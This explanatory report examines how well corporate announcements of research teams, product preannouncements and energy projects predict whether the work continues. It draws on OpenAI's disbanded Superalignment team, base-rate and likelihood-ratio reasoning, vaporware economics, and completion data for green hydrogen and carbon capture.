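# How well public announcements predict whether corporate technology programs continue

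## What counts as a program continuing, and how is prediction measured?

Companies announce research programs, pilots, teams and pledges well before they have done the work. Some of these efforts run to the end of their plan. Companies end others, fold them into other departments, or stop mentioning them. Investors, patients, job applicants and regulators plan around these announcements, so it matters how often the work continues and whether the announcement helps predict it. No study has measured this across industries. The evidence comes from separate research on drug trials, technology projects, corporate investment units and government agencies, and from the record of safety teams and written safety commitments at AI developers. A program here means a named, staffed corporate effort with a stated aim, such as a drug project, a pilot or a safety team.

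On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named two leaders, cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. It set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, invited job applications, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing capacity used for AI research). In May 2024, less than a year later, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

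The announcement included two well-known names, a deadline, a percentage and some vacancies. Outsiders could not tell how much compute the promised 20% was, or how much of it would arrive each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team did not know either. According to one source, management never explained whether the compute would come in equal yearly portions or start small, with most of it arriving in the fourth year. Outsiders also had no record of how often comparable teams had lasted, with and without such promises, so although the details in the announcement could make the team sound durable, nobody could use them to calculate the probability that it would last.

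### Four outcomes, and four things that can end

A program counts as continuing if the promised work is still going on, with comparable resources, at a stated later date. In a cancellation, the work stops. In an absorption, the company dissolves the unit and moves its people or tasks to other units, and the work may or may not go on. In a silent lapse, the program, or only the reporting on it, ends without a public statement.

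Sohmen (2002), in *Project termination*, describes four ways a project can end, taken from Meredith and Mantel. In extinction, the project stops outright, whether it succeeded or failed. In addition, it becomes a largely independent part of the parent organization. In integration, its output is spread through the parent's daily operations. In starvation, the project formally continues, but the organization withholds money, people and materials. Sohmen adds suspension, in which the organization shelves a project and may resume it later. Starvation is the hardest of these for an outsider to spot, because the project's name and web page can remain for years after the work stops.

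The end of Superalignment fits more than one of these descriptions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported OpenAI's account that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. That is absorption, and two facts support it: OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff, and John Schulman, another cofounder, was to be scientific lead for alignment work, according to Daily Maverick (2024). But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute never came near the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. If they are right, and the program is defined by the compute promise, it was not continuing as announced even while the team existed, and starvation is the better word. OpenAI confirmed the dissolution, so the team did not lapse silently, but the company did not answer Kahn's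 questions about the compute. A later OpenAI group came closer to a silent lapse, since its ending became public through a reporter, in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Much of the disagreement over whether a program continued goes away if observers record its name, people, budget and function separately. US government agencies provide clearer examples than companies do. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports that the Bureau of Mines lost its name, its personnel and most of its functions in the mid-1990s. The National Biological Service lost its independence in the same period, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions. A list of closed agencies would not show these differences.

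The Superalignment name ended in May 2024, though its people stayed on for a time. According to the sources, the budget had never arrived. The function formally continued under Schulman, but Fortune (2024) reported that he and several other safety researchers had also left by August. An observer who coded the case as absorption in May would have needed to check it again three months later. Companies and their critics disagree about how absorption usually affects the work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility staff, and that all the companies saw a benefit in having the work happen throughout the organization. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in decisions. Settling this requires later evidence of the work, such as papers, test results or staff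 time, because an organization chart is not enough.

The definition of an ending also affects how many programs are counted as ended. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of how long public bodies last. Some researchers counted a body as ended only when the government abolished it outright. Others counted mergers, and some counted a change of name. Across the eleven studies with usable figures, the share of bodies that ended ranged from 37% to 75%, though some of that spread arose because the studies covered different populations and periods. The paper recommends replacing the single category of "termination" with a separate code for each kind of transition (a renaming, a merger, a split, an abolition), so that later researchers can apply a strict or a loose definition to the same data. The same practice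 would suit corporate teams, which are reorganized at least as often as they are closed outright.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Once the outcomes are clearly defined, the strength of a signal can be calculated with tools from medical testing. The base rate, which doctors call the pretest probability, is the share of comparable programs that continue, before considering any particular signal. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a common form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India. A patient of that age who visits a general eye clinic there therefore has a 2.5% probability of having the disease, before any history or examination.

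The likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears among programs that continue than among those that end:

likelihood ratio = (share of continuing programs with the signal) ÷ (share of ending programs with the signal)

*Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes a likelihood ratio of 1 as uninformative. To update a base rate, one converts it to odds (the chance of continuing divided by the chance of ending), multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

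The following table uses invented numbers for 200 programs. Of these, 100 continue and 100 end, so the base rate of continuation is 50%.

| Signal (invented data) | Seen among the 100 that continue | Seen among the 100 that end | Likelihood ratio | Chance of continuing if the signal is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
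| A more selective signal | 60 | 15 | 4 | 80% | 32% |

In the first row, companies announced 170 of the 200 programs, and 90 of those 170 continued. An announcement therefore raises the estimated chance of continuing by three points, from 50% to 53%. The lack of an announcement would matter more, lowering the chance to 33%, but only 30 programs went unannounced. A signal shared by nearly every program cannot do much to distinguish those that continue from those that do not. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it costs the speaker about the same whether or not it is true, and such statements should have ratios near 1. The selective signal in the second row is more like a costly signal, an action much more expensive for a company that does not intend to follow through.

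The base rate still matters when the signal is good. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a program from a group in which only 10% continue has about a 31% chance of continuing, so it will still probably end. Even people who work with such signals every day can misjudge them badly. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* inferred the ratios that clinicians were implicitly using from their estimates before and after a test result. For a positive exercise stress test, used to look for poor blood supply to the heart, the median implied ratio was 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. If the chance of disease is 50% before the test, a ratio of 21 raises it to 95%, but the supported ratios raise it to only about 70%. For urine cultures, the clinicians' ratio matched the evidence. But clinicians have published accuracy figures to learn from, and readers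 of corporate announcements have almost none.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

The statement "half of programs continue" is incomplete without a time period. The hazard is the chance that a program still running ends in the next period, and the survival rate is the share still running after a given time. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the share surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A hazard of 20% a year, again an invented figure, leaves 80% of programs after one year, 64% after two, 51% after three and about a third after five. At that hazard, it is fairly ordinary for a team to dissolve in its first year, and a four-year plan has about a 41% chance of running its full course.

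Totals can mislead when the period they cover isn't given. In two of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, 75% and 72% of the public bodies ended, but the studies covered different lengths of time, so the averages were 1.0% and 3.1% a year.

A program's risk of ending is seldom constant over time. Ma (2020), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, followed 381 units, launched between 1980 and 2006, through which US industrial companies invested in start-ups. The median unit lasted about four years. At a constant risk, that median would leave some 18% of units running after ten years, but around 27% lasted longer than that, while 46% actively invested for three years or less. Either units are more likely to close in their early years, or the sample mixes short-lived units with longer-lived ones. Events also change the risk. Lewis found that government agencies were more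 likely to be terminated once their creators' political opponents came to power. A change of chief executive had no such effect on the venture units. Ma found instead that parent companies tended to close units once the parent's own innovation had recovered, which suggests that many units ended because they had served their purpose.

Censoring is the problem of not knowing a program's full lifetime because it is still running when the data end. Of the agencies Lewis studied, 38% still existed at the end of 1997. Dropping such cases would make programs look too fragile, while counting them as permanent successes would make them look too durable. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses each case for as long as it was observed. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that this method assumes cases that drop out of view have the same prospects as those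 that stay in view. Corporate programs are likely to violate this assumption. If companies publish less about a program because it is in trouble, the programs that disappear from the record are more likely to end than those that remain, and the estimated survival rate will be too high.

### What the data leave out

An announcement can help predict whether a project will finish even if most announced projects do not. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 of 100 announced projects reach completion. If only 5 of 100 comparable unannounced projects do, an announced project is four times as likely to finish as an unannounced one. (The likelihood ratio is 1.75, which raises the overall base rate of 12.5% to 20%.) If 20 of the unannounced projects also finish, the ratio is 1 and the announcement has no predictive value. Telling these cases apart requires data on the unannounced projects,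 which companies rarely let outsiders see.

In medicine, researchers can find trials that left no public record by checking the files of research ethics committees. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) used files from committees in four countries, which had to approve each trial before it started. Of 347 trials approved in 2016, 20 never appeared in a public registry, and 18 of those 20 never published results either. A researcher relying on registries and journals would have missed those 18 trials, a small share (about 5%) in a field where registration is mandatory. Corporate research has no equivalent of the ethics committee's files, so the share of its programs missing from public records is unknown.

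Unreported endings distort the data even for programs in the public record. In *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies*, Li and Li (2026) examined 493 registered studies of a form of heart and lung support. The registry listed 197 as completed, 20 as terminated and 114 as "unknown". Some of the unknown studies may have finished without anyone updating the entry, and others may have been abandoned. Of the studies marked completed or terminated, 9% were terminated. If every unknown study had also stopped early, the figure would be 40%. Speich and colleagues reduced this kind of uncertainty by contacting ethics committees and 89 investigators directly, which left only 13 unclear cases. Discontinued trials in their study had nearly five times the odds of having no public results, so missing results were a weak sign that a trial had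 ended early.

The way a sample is chosen can also favor one outcome. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 US government agencies, about 6%, had ended, which helped support a belief that agencies are nearly immortal. Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, which removed many of the short-lived ones. Lewis instead took agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 of 426 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59%, though the article prints 62%.

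Press coverage of corporate programs probably has the opposite bias, toward failures. Several news organizations covered Superalignment because a famous founder left and a colleague complained in public. A team of 25 that kept working for four years would have made little news. Collecting such failures gives only the denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often failed programs began with a confident announcement. Most of them may have, but the same could be true of most programs that lasted.

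A delayed program is easy to mistake for a cancelled one, especially when the only evidence is a lack of news. Where a company had disclosed no clear end date for its venture unit, Ma used the date of the last investment. This rule is sensible, but units that lasted eight years had a median of four consecutive years without a new investment, and an observer in the middle of such a pause could easily have concluded that they had closed. Speich and colleagues counted a trial as discontinued if its investigators said it was or if it recruited less than 90% of the planned participants. They counted it as unclear if its record was still marked "ongoing" after two years without an update. By these criteria, 31% of trials were discontinued, including a few that stopped early because the treatment had already shown a benefit. The length of follow-up also matters, since results for trials approved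 in 2012 were available for 82% after eight and a half years and for 87% after ten.

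## Why do companies announce programs they may not finish?

A company gets some of the benefits of a program as soon as it announces it, but most of the costs come later, when it has to do the work. Customers may put off buying from a competitor, and the competitor may drop similar plans. Partners start to prepare, and the company looks more advanced to investors and recruits. If the program ends a year later, the company has still had a year of these benefits. How far readers can trust an announcement depends partly on how much a company would lose by making a false one. Economists have studied this mostly through preannouncements, which are announcements of products well before they go on sale. The computer industry calls a preannounced product that arrives very late or never "vaporware".

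### Cheap talk and costly signals

In the simplest model, a company knows whether it intends to finish a program, but a reader, such as a customer or an investor, does not. The company sends a message, and the reader must decide what to do, such as wait for the new product or buy an existing one, before learning the truth. If the message is cheap talk, the company faces no extra penalty for lying.

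Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the reader to know the truth. A manufacturer that tells a supplier how many parts it will need next year has little reason to lie, because a false number would leave it with too many or too few parts. When their interests partly conflict, the sender may prefer to be vague. Levy (1995), in *Vaporware*, describes an earlier model by Crawford and Sobel in which the messages are imprecise but not false. But if the company wants the same response whatever the truth is, readers should ignore the message. For example, a company that wants customers to wait for its product will encourage them to wait whether the product is good or bad. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), also titled *Vaporware*, show that such a one-off announcement cannot convey any information.

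A costly signal is good evidence that a company means to build a product only if a bluffing company would lose money by sending it. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth $10 million to a company, whether or not it means to build the product. A $5 million launch event is not good evidence of intent, because a bluffing company would still come out $5 million ahead. A non-cancellable $30 million order for parts is much better evidence. A company that intends to build the product needs the parts anyway, but a bluffing company would have to resell them. If it recovered half the price, it would lose $15 million to gain $10 million. If the company could cancel the same order for a $2 million fee, bluffing would be profitable again, so the cost of backing out matters more than the size of the commitment.

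The timing of the cost also matters. Spending that a company cannot recover shows that it was serious at the time, but gives it no reason to continue once its plans change. A penalty for cancelling does give it a reason, and an AI lab could accept such a penalty by, for example, giving an outside body contractual control over computing capacity for safety research.

### Misleading customers

In Levy's model, a firm will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5. The firm knows the date, but its customers do not. A competitor sells a similar product and will never upgrade it. Each product becomes more useful as more people own it, so customers want to join the network that will have the upgrade. They will pay extra for the firm's existing product in the period just before they expect the new one. A firm that won't be ready until date 5 can therefore collect this premium early by announcing date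 3.

The lie benefits a firm only if enough customers believe it, which depends on what they thought beforehand. The table shows each firm's first announcement, where *x* and *y* are the probabilities that customers initially give to dates 3 and 4.

| Customers' initial beliefs | Firm ready at date 3 announces | Firm ready at date 4 announces | Firm ready at date 5 announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* above 1/2, *y* above 1/3 | 3 | 3 (false) | 3 (false) |
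| *x* above 1/2, *y* below 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 3 (false) |
| *x* below 1/2, *y* above 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (false) |
| *x* below 1/2, *y* below 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the first row, all three firms announce the same date, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and customers rely only on the trust they already had. When date 3 passes without an upgrade, customers revise their opinion of the firm. The slowest firm admits that it will need until date 5, but by the time it admits this, it has already taken customers from its competitor. Levy describes this as cashing in on a reputation for truthful announcements. In the last row, no firm lies, because customers would not believe the lie. The model implies that a reputation for honesty makes a false announcement more profitable. However, it covers only one upgrade, so the firm has no need to protect the credibility of later announcements. The model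 also leaves out honest mistakes.

Choi and colleagues add a second product. In their model, a firm announces whether its coming product is of high or low quality, and firms differ in how likely their research is to produce a good one. A firm with a poor product can lie and attract more customers now, or tell the truth and have more customers trust it next time. Leaving aside the discount for future profits, it tells the truth if:

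(extra customers next time) × (expected profit per customer next time) ≥ (extra customers from lying now) × (profit per customer on the poor product)

Suppose that lying would bring in 100 extra customers now and that a record of honesty would bring in 50 next time. Each customer is worth $1 if the product is poor and $3 if it is good. For a firm that is sure to make another poor product, honesty is worth $50 and lying is worth $100. For a firm that is sure to make a good one, honesty is worth $150. The two sides balance at a 50% chance of a good product, so firms with better prospects than that tell the truth and the others lie. (The figures are invented, and in the full model the numbers of customers depend on how honest they expect firms to be.)

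Some customers still end up waiting for a disappointing product. But customers know that some firms lie, and they discount announcements accordingly. Choi and colleagues show that customers are better off on average than if firms could make no announcements. In the model, customers can't rely on a firm's second and last announcement, because the firm no longer needs their trust. Customers might be worse off if each one's choice affected the others, as in Levy's model.

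### Misleading competitors

A company may instead be trying to influence its competitors. Choi and colleagues summarize a model by Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) in which a firm announces a product it may not build in order to fool rivals into not developing their own. The model includes a cost for making a false announcement, so firms have reason to stay truthful when this cost exceeds the value of keeping a rival out. Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao assumed the cost without explaining where it comes from.

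In *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, Haan (2003) studied a similar case in which only the established firm knows whether it has a new product to sell. In this model, every established firm claims to have one, so observers cannot tell from the claim which firms do. Consumers can be worse off even when the product is real.

*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models an established firm that is unsure whether its new product will find a market. The firm and a potential competitor each have a private forecast. Announcing a plan warns the competitor that it will face a rival, but may also suggest that the market is promising. Silence can make the competitor pessimistic about the market. A firm that forecasts poorly and has little to gain from telling customers early prefers to bluff. A firm that forecasts well but has little to gain from telling customers early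 stays silent even when it is developing the product, which misleads the competitor. Firms that forecast well and have a lot to gain from telling customers early make truthful announcements, even if bluffing carries no penalty afterwards.

### Which announced products ship late?

Lateness is easier to measure than intent. Bayus, Jain and Rao collected data on 123 key software products that companies announced before introducing them, between 1985 and 1995. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004) report in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* that 47% of these products were more than three months late, and that larger firms were less likely to have delays that long.

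Wu and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 1,252 executives, mostly heads of marketing, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications companies. They asked about the latest product that each executive's business unit had preannounced in the previous two years. Of the 201 who replied, 113 described a usable case. Eighty of the 113 products (71%) missed the announced date. Those 80 were late by an average of 9.3 weeks, and the longest delay was a year.

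Most of these delays were inconvenient rather than scandalous. Wu and colleagues measured delay as the gap between the promised and actual launch dates, which can only be calculated for products that launched. Their survey therefore doesn't show how often companies cancel products they have announced.

The executives also rated the product and their company, mostly on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated change in delay for each additional point, with the other factors held constant.

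| Factor | Estimated change in delay, in weeks |
|---|---|
| Company announced the product to answer or preempt a competitor | +0.46 |
| Product would take sales from the company's existing products | +0.47 |
| Product is innovative | +0.62 |
| Company dominates its market | −0.44 |
| Partners have the power to punish a delay | −0.62 |
| Senior managers emphasize delivering on time | −0.41 |
| Departments coordinate well | −1.12 |

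The effects on actual delays would be somewhat smaller than these estimates because the statistical model allows for products that were on time. Coordination between departments has the largest estimate, but outsiders can rarely observe it. A competitive motive is easier to spot because the company announces its product around the same time as a rival does. But going from the bottom to the top of the scale for competitive motive adds less than three weeks to the estimated delay, so a reader who guessed the motive correctly would learn only a little about when the product would ship.

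### Bluffs, optimism and changes of plan

A broken promise can look the same from outside whether the company was bluffing, was too optimistic, or changed its plans later. The word "vaporware" covers more than one of these cases. Orrison (1997), in *Comment*, quotes a definition by Levy that ranges from honest announcements that turn out wrong to knowingly false ones. The model in Levy's paper covers only knowingly false announcements.

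In a 1995 case involving Microsoft, the Justice Department took the position that a preannouncement breaks US antitrust law only if the company knows it is false and it contributes to market power. Levy, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, thought this could be extremely difficult to prove. Wu and colleagues agree, and say proof would usually require something like internal emails or a record of a meeting. Showing that a company was responding to a competitor would not be enough.

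An announcement is more likely to be a bluff when the company gains from it immediately and can reverse it with little loss, and when outsiders can do little to punish the company. Timing is only weak evidence. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 25% of preannouncements were responses to a competitor's announcement or launch, and many such responses are presumably sincere. For example, when Airbus announced plans for a double-decker jet, Boeing responded with plans for a larger 747. It then withdrew them in favor of a faster, smaller aircraft, and later put that on hold too. Boeing may have been bluffing, or it may have planned hastily or changed its view of the market.

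When a company is honestly optimistic about a program, the signs that it may not finish are in the work itself. New technology makes a launch date harder to predict, and the people who announce the date may not be the ones who have to meet it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Monarch Computer promised textile companies a new knitting machine within six months. Its director of software development said the people selling the machine had not considered that the software might be difficult to write. A reader could have asked whether the engineers had agreed to the date. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies could announce probabilities for a range of launch dates instead of a single deadline, which would at least show how uncertain they are.

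An announcement may give no sign that a company will later change its plans. Wu and colleagues had expected companies to hurry when a new product threatened sales of an existing one, because customers stop buying the old product while they wait. Osborne Computer went bankrupt after a premature announcement had this effect. But in the survey, products that threatened existing sales were later than others. One explanation they offer is that managers become less willing to risk a profitable product as the launch approaches. IBM, for instance, developed a new processor design and then delayed using it. Such a company may have been sincere when it made the announcement, so readers need to watch for later changes in costs, leadership and strategy.

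### Do companies announce delays and cancellations?

A company that changes its plans also has to decide whether to tell anyone. Schatzel, Calantone and Droge (2008), in *Unfortunately The Introduction Of Our New Product Will Be Delayed*, surveyed chief executives and other top managers of US manufacturers with at least 200 employees. Of the 689 who replied, 211 said their company generally announced new products in advance. Those 211 rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that their company would generally make a formal public announcement if it delayed or cancelled a product.

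Agreement was stronger at companies that wanted a prominent reputation, in innovative industries, and where customers had to plan, train staff or replace equipment before they could use the product. A company's general openness with information made almost no difference, and the effect of tough competition was not statistically significant. All of these relationships were weak, and the paper's test statistic implies that the five factors together explained only about 9% of the variation in the answers. The executives were describing their companies' usual practice, and Schatzel and colleagues did not compare the answers with actual delays or cancellations.

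If the answers are accurate, a program with no outside customers is more likely to end without an announcement than a product that other businesses have prepared for. Internal research teams usually have no outside customers. People who followed a team's work may be disappointed when it ends, but few will have bought equipment or trained staff in anticipation of that work.

### How strong is the punishment for a broken promise?

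The main argument against this suspicion is that companies face consequences for what they announce. In a 1983 book on the US government's antitrust case against IBM, which Choi and colleagues quote, Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood argued that broken promises "can be expected to lead quickly to a loss of credibility and sales," and that deliberate falsehood was therefore highly improbable. More recently, Mukherjee (2017), in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that antitrust law, press scrutiny and online discussion make vaporware too expensive in many industries, but builds this cost into a model and does not measure it. One of the paper's own examples is evidence against the argument. In 2011 HP announced a tablet in response to Apple's iPad 2, which persuaded some HP users to put off switching, although HP's effort then failed.

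Hendricks and Singhal (1997), whose results Wu and colleagues report, found direct evidence that investors dislike delays. They studied 101 firms that missed product deadlines. When the firms announced the delays, their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars. The fall may be only partly a punishment for breaking a promise, since a late product also means lost sales. The estimate also covers only delays that firms disclosed. If disclosure itself triggers the fall, a company has a reason to say nothing for as long as it can.

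The survey by Wu and colleagues offers a weaker test of whether outside pressure works. If it does, delays should be shorter at dominant companies, which attract more scrutiny, and when partners can retaliate. Both estimates point in that direction, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The finding that larger software firms had fewer long delays also fits the argument, although those firms may simply have more resources to finish on time. A company can be punished for a broken promise only if someone notices and can act on it, and outside product markets there may be no such person. A company that misses an emissions target, for example, often faces no penalty.

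Investors might also protect themselves by ignoring announcements that companies can easily reverse. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after preannouncements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not respond to easily reversible ones. Mishra, Atav and Dalman (2020), in *Do buzz and evidence really matter in product preannouncements?*, examined 219 preannouncements reported in the *Wall Street Journal* between 2005 and 2015. Those with evidence alone produced better stock returns than those with publicity alone or those with both. However, *How broadly do product preannouncement performance effects generalize* reports a positive effect on share prices regardless of product type or context.

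Another study, described in a Binghamton University article, examined 149 product launches between 2005 and 2018. It compared launches that followed costly announcements, where the company would lose money if it did not introduce the product, with launches that followed costless ones, where it would not. According to emlyon business school, launches after costless announcements pleasantly surprised investors and raised share prices, while investors already expected the launches after costly announcements. This suggests that investors did not fully believe the costless announcements. But every product in the study reached the market, so the study cannot show whether costly announcements were followed by launches more often.

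Investors' doubts are useful to other readers only if they are accurate. MSUToday (2017) reported on a study of US car preannouncements from 2001 to 2014, in which investors' reactions correctly anticipated a product's later performance only 48% to 55% of the time. The study tested how well finished products did, not whether companies finished them. According to AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), the reactions were more reliable for incremental improvements, for brands with strong reputations, when there was less competition, when the company advertised, and when the announcement was detailed and truthful. Outsiders can check most of these conditions on the day of an announcement, but they usually cannot check whether it is truthful.

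## How many announced technology projects and pilots go ahead?

The survey of preannounced computer products could not show how often companies cancel them. The record is fuller for energy projects, because hydrogen and carbon capture plants are large, need permits and often depend on public money. Researchers can list these plants when companies announce them and later check whether they were built. Companies in both industries have finished on time only a small part of what they announced, and most of the planned carbon capture capacity never operated.

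### Green hydrogen

Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a database of announced plants and gives each one a permanent reference number. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025) used the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions to follow 190 projects due to start in 2023, then checked which ones were running.

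According to the 2021 edition, companies planned to add 4.3 GW in 2023. They finished 0.3 GW, or 7% of that amount. The table shows what happened to the capacity on the first two lists.

| Edition of the database | Capacity due in 2023 | Finished on time | Late | Disappeared from the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 GW | almost none | 86% | 14% |
| 2022 | 2.6 GW | 3% | 76% | 21% |

The 7% compares two totals, and it overstates the chance that a project on the 2021 list started on time. Almost none of those projects did. Most of the 0.3 GW came from plants that were added to the 2023 schedule later, either because they were newly announced or because they had been delayed from an earlier year.

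The final outcome of most of the sample is unknown, because nobody could tell in 2024 which of the late plants would eventually start. The "disappeared" group contains every project that was in one edition and missing from a later one, some of which may not have been cancelled. But the database may also still list cancelled projects, since it is often unclear whether or when a company has scrapped one. The 14% is therefore only a rough guide to how much capacity companies had abandoned.

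The rate for 2022 was similar, at 6%. In an earlier version of the paper, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2024) gave 2% for that year, but much of the difference seems to come from what they counted. The 2% was the share of the 2021 list that companies finished on time. With plants added to the schedule later, the earlier version's figures give about 5%. Both years may have been unusually bad, since they followed the pandemic and an energy crisis in Europe, and interest rates were rising.

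A later figure suggests that the problem lasted. In IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, Ueckerdt reports that companies delivered on time 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW announced a year earlier, or 4%. The year appears to be 2024, for which the 2025 paper had counted just over 12 GW. The 7% rate for 2023 was based on a list made two years ahead. The 2022 list, made one year ahead, gives about 12%, which is a fairer comparison with the 4%. The rate fell from 12% to 4% even though companies completed more capacity, because the amount they had announced grew almost fivefold. Total electrolyser capacity has grown by more than 50% a year over the past five years, even though companies missed most of their announced dates.

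Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that some companies announce plants to attract attention or subsidies, but they cannot separate this motive from honest optimism with their data. They also describe more ordinary obstacles: electrolysers became more expensive, few customers would commit to buying the hydrogen, and governments were slow to deliver promised support. In 2024, green hydrogen cost more than seven times as much as natural gas without a carbon price. Their central estimate is that, without carbon pricing, completing every plant announced for 2030 would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies. Governments had announced about $0.3 trillion. A reader could have predicted from that gap that many of the plants would not be built on time, without knowing why the companies had announced them.

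### Final investment decisions

A final investment decision (FID) is the point at which a project's owners commit the money to build it. Before an FID, they pay for feasibility studies, engineering design and permit applications, which cost much less than the plant. Afterwards, they order equipment and sign construction contracts, and would lose much of the money committed if they stopped. An FID is therefore a more credible sign that a project will go ahead than an announcement alone, which commits the owners to much less.

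In the 2022 edition of the database, about 1.2 of the 2.6 GW due in 2023 had a final investment decision (FID) or was already under construction. Companies finished 8% of that capacity on time, and none of the rest. All of the capacity finished on time had an FID, compared with about 44% of the capacity that was late or disappeared, a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. An FID therefore roughly doubled the chance of finishing on time, from about 4% to 8%. The lack of an FID was more informative, since no project without one met its date.

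According to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review* (2026), a hydrogen project usually takes one to four years to get from a final investment decision (FID) to operation. A plant due in 2023 whose owners had not committed the money by late 2022 was therefore almost certain to be late, and a reader could have seen this by comparing the announced date with the normal construction time. The same check applies to current plans. Companies have announced plants that could make 27 million tonnes (Mt) of low-emissions hydrogen a year by 2030, including hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture. The IEA warns that 22 Mt of this could lose any chance of starting by 2030 unless the owners make investment decisions by early 2027.

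An FID seems to predict whether a project will survive better than it predicts whether the project will be on time. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the review, the production announced for 2030 fell from 37 to 27 Mt. The IEA attributes 30% of the fall to cancellations, which is equivalent to about 8% of the earlier total. Projects at an advanced stage accounted for less than 0.025 Mt of the cancelled production. Those with an FID or under construction could make about 3.2 Mt a year, so their cancellation rate was below 1% over the same period.

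The true gap may be smaller, because outsiders cannot always tell when a company has made an FID. The IEA had counted several Chinese projects as having an FID because their owners had invited bids for electrolysers or started preparing the site. A year later, little had happened or the owners had suspended the bidding, so the IEA moved the projects back to the feasibility stage. If those owners now cancel, the cancellations will count against projects without an FID, making projects with one look safer than they were. A signed construction contract or a large equipment order is better evidence than a company's description of its own progress.

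### Why so few projects are officially cancelled

The hydrogen industry's own figures are much more favorable. H2Tech's *Global H2 industry surpasses $110 B in committed investment* (2025) covered a report by the Hydrogen Council, an industry body, and the consultancy McKinsey. They counted more than 1,700 projects announced since 2020, of which companies had publicly cancelled about 50, or 3%, in the previous 18 months. They described the cancellations as natural attrition in a maturing industry.

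This figure is compatible with the 7%, because most projects that miss their dates are never publicly cancelled. Cancellations accounted for less than a third of the fall in the IEA's total. Another 25% came from projects that companies had postponed beyond 2030, and 15% from projects they had paused. Most of the remainder came from projects that the IEA calls "dormant", meaning that nobody had reported progress on them for at least three years. The IEA removed these from its total without waiting for company announcements. Some may resume, but companies have probably abandoned many of them without saying so.

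Counting projects also gives a different result from adding up their capacity. About half of the fall came from electrolysis projects of a gigawatt or more that companies had planned for export. A few of these can have more capacity than dozens of small plants, so cancelling a small number of projects may remove much of the promised production.

Carbon capture in Europe shows a similar pattern. Reid (2026), in *Europe's potential carbon capture and storage project pipeline is losing steam*, reports that companies cancelled projects in 2025 that would have captured 5.4 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, more than the 4.2 Mt in projects that reached a final investment decision. But the cancelled capacity was less than 3% of the 201 Mt a year that companies had proposed, so most of the proposed capacity neither went ahead nor was cancelled that year.

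When companies do announce a cancellation, their explanations may be incomplete. The developers of the cancelled European hydrogen projects blamed weak demand, planning problems and uncertain funding. Reid suspects that high costs and technical difficulty also contributed, although the official statements did not mention them. Air Products was more direct about the Louisiana plant it dropped in 2026, saying it no longer expected the plant to earn an adequate return (Argus Media, 2026). ExxonMobil, BP and Equinor also cancelled large hydrogen projects in 2025 or 2026, so a big, wealthy backer does not guarantee that a project will go ahead.

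### Carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory, or from natural gas during processing, and puts it underground. Companies have proposed such plants for decades, so more final outcomes are known than for hydrogen. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, calculated that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 failed, with a rate above 90% in electricity generation. They found a much lower failure rate, 45%, for US plans from 1972 to 1982 for nuclear power, which is also expensive and complex.

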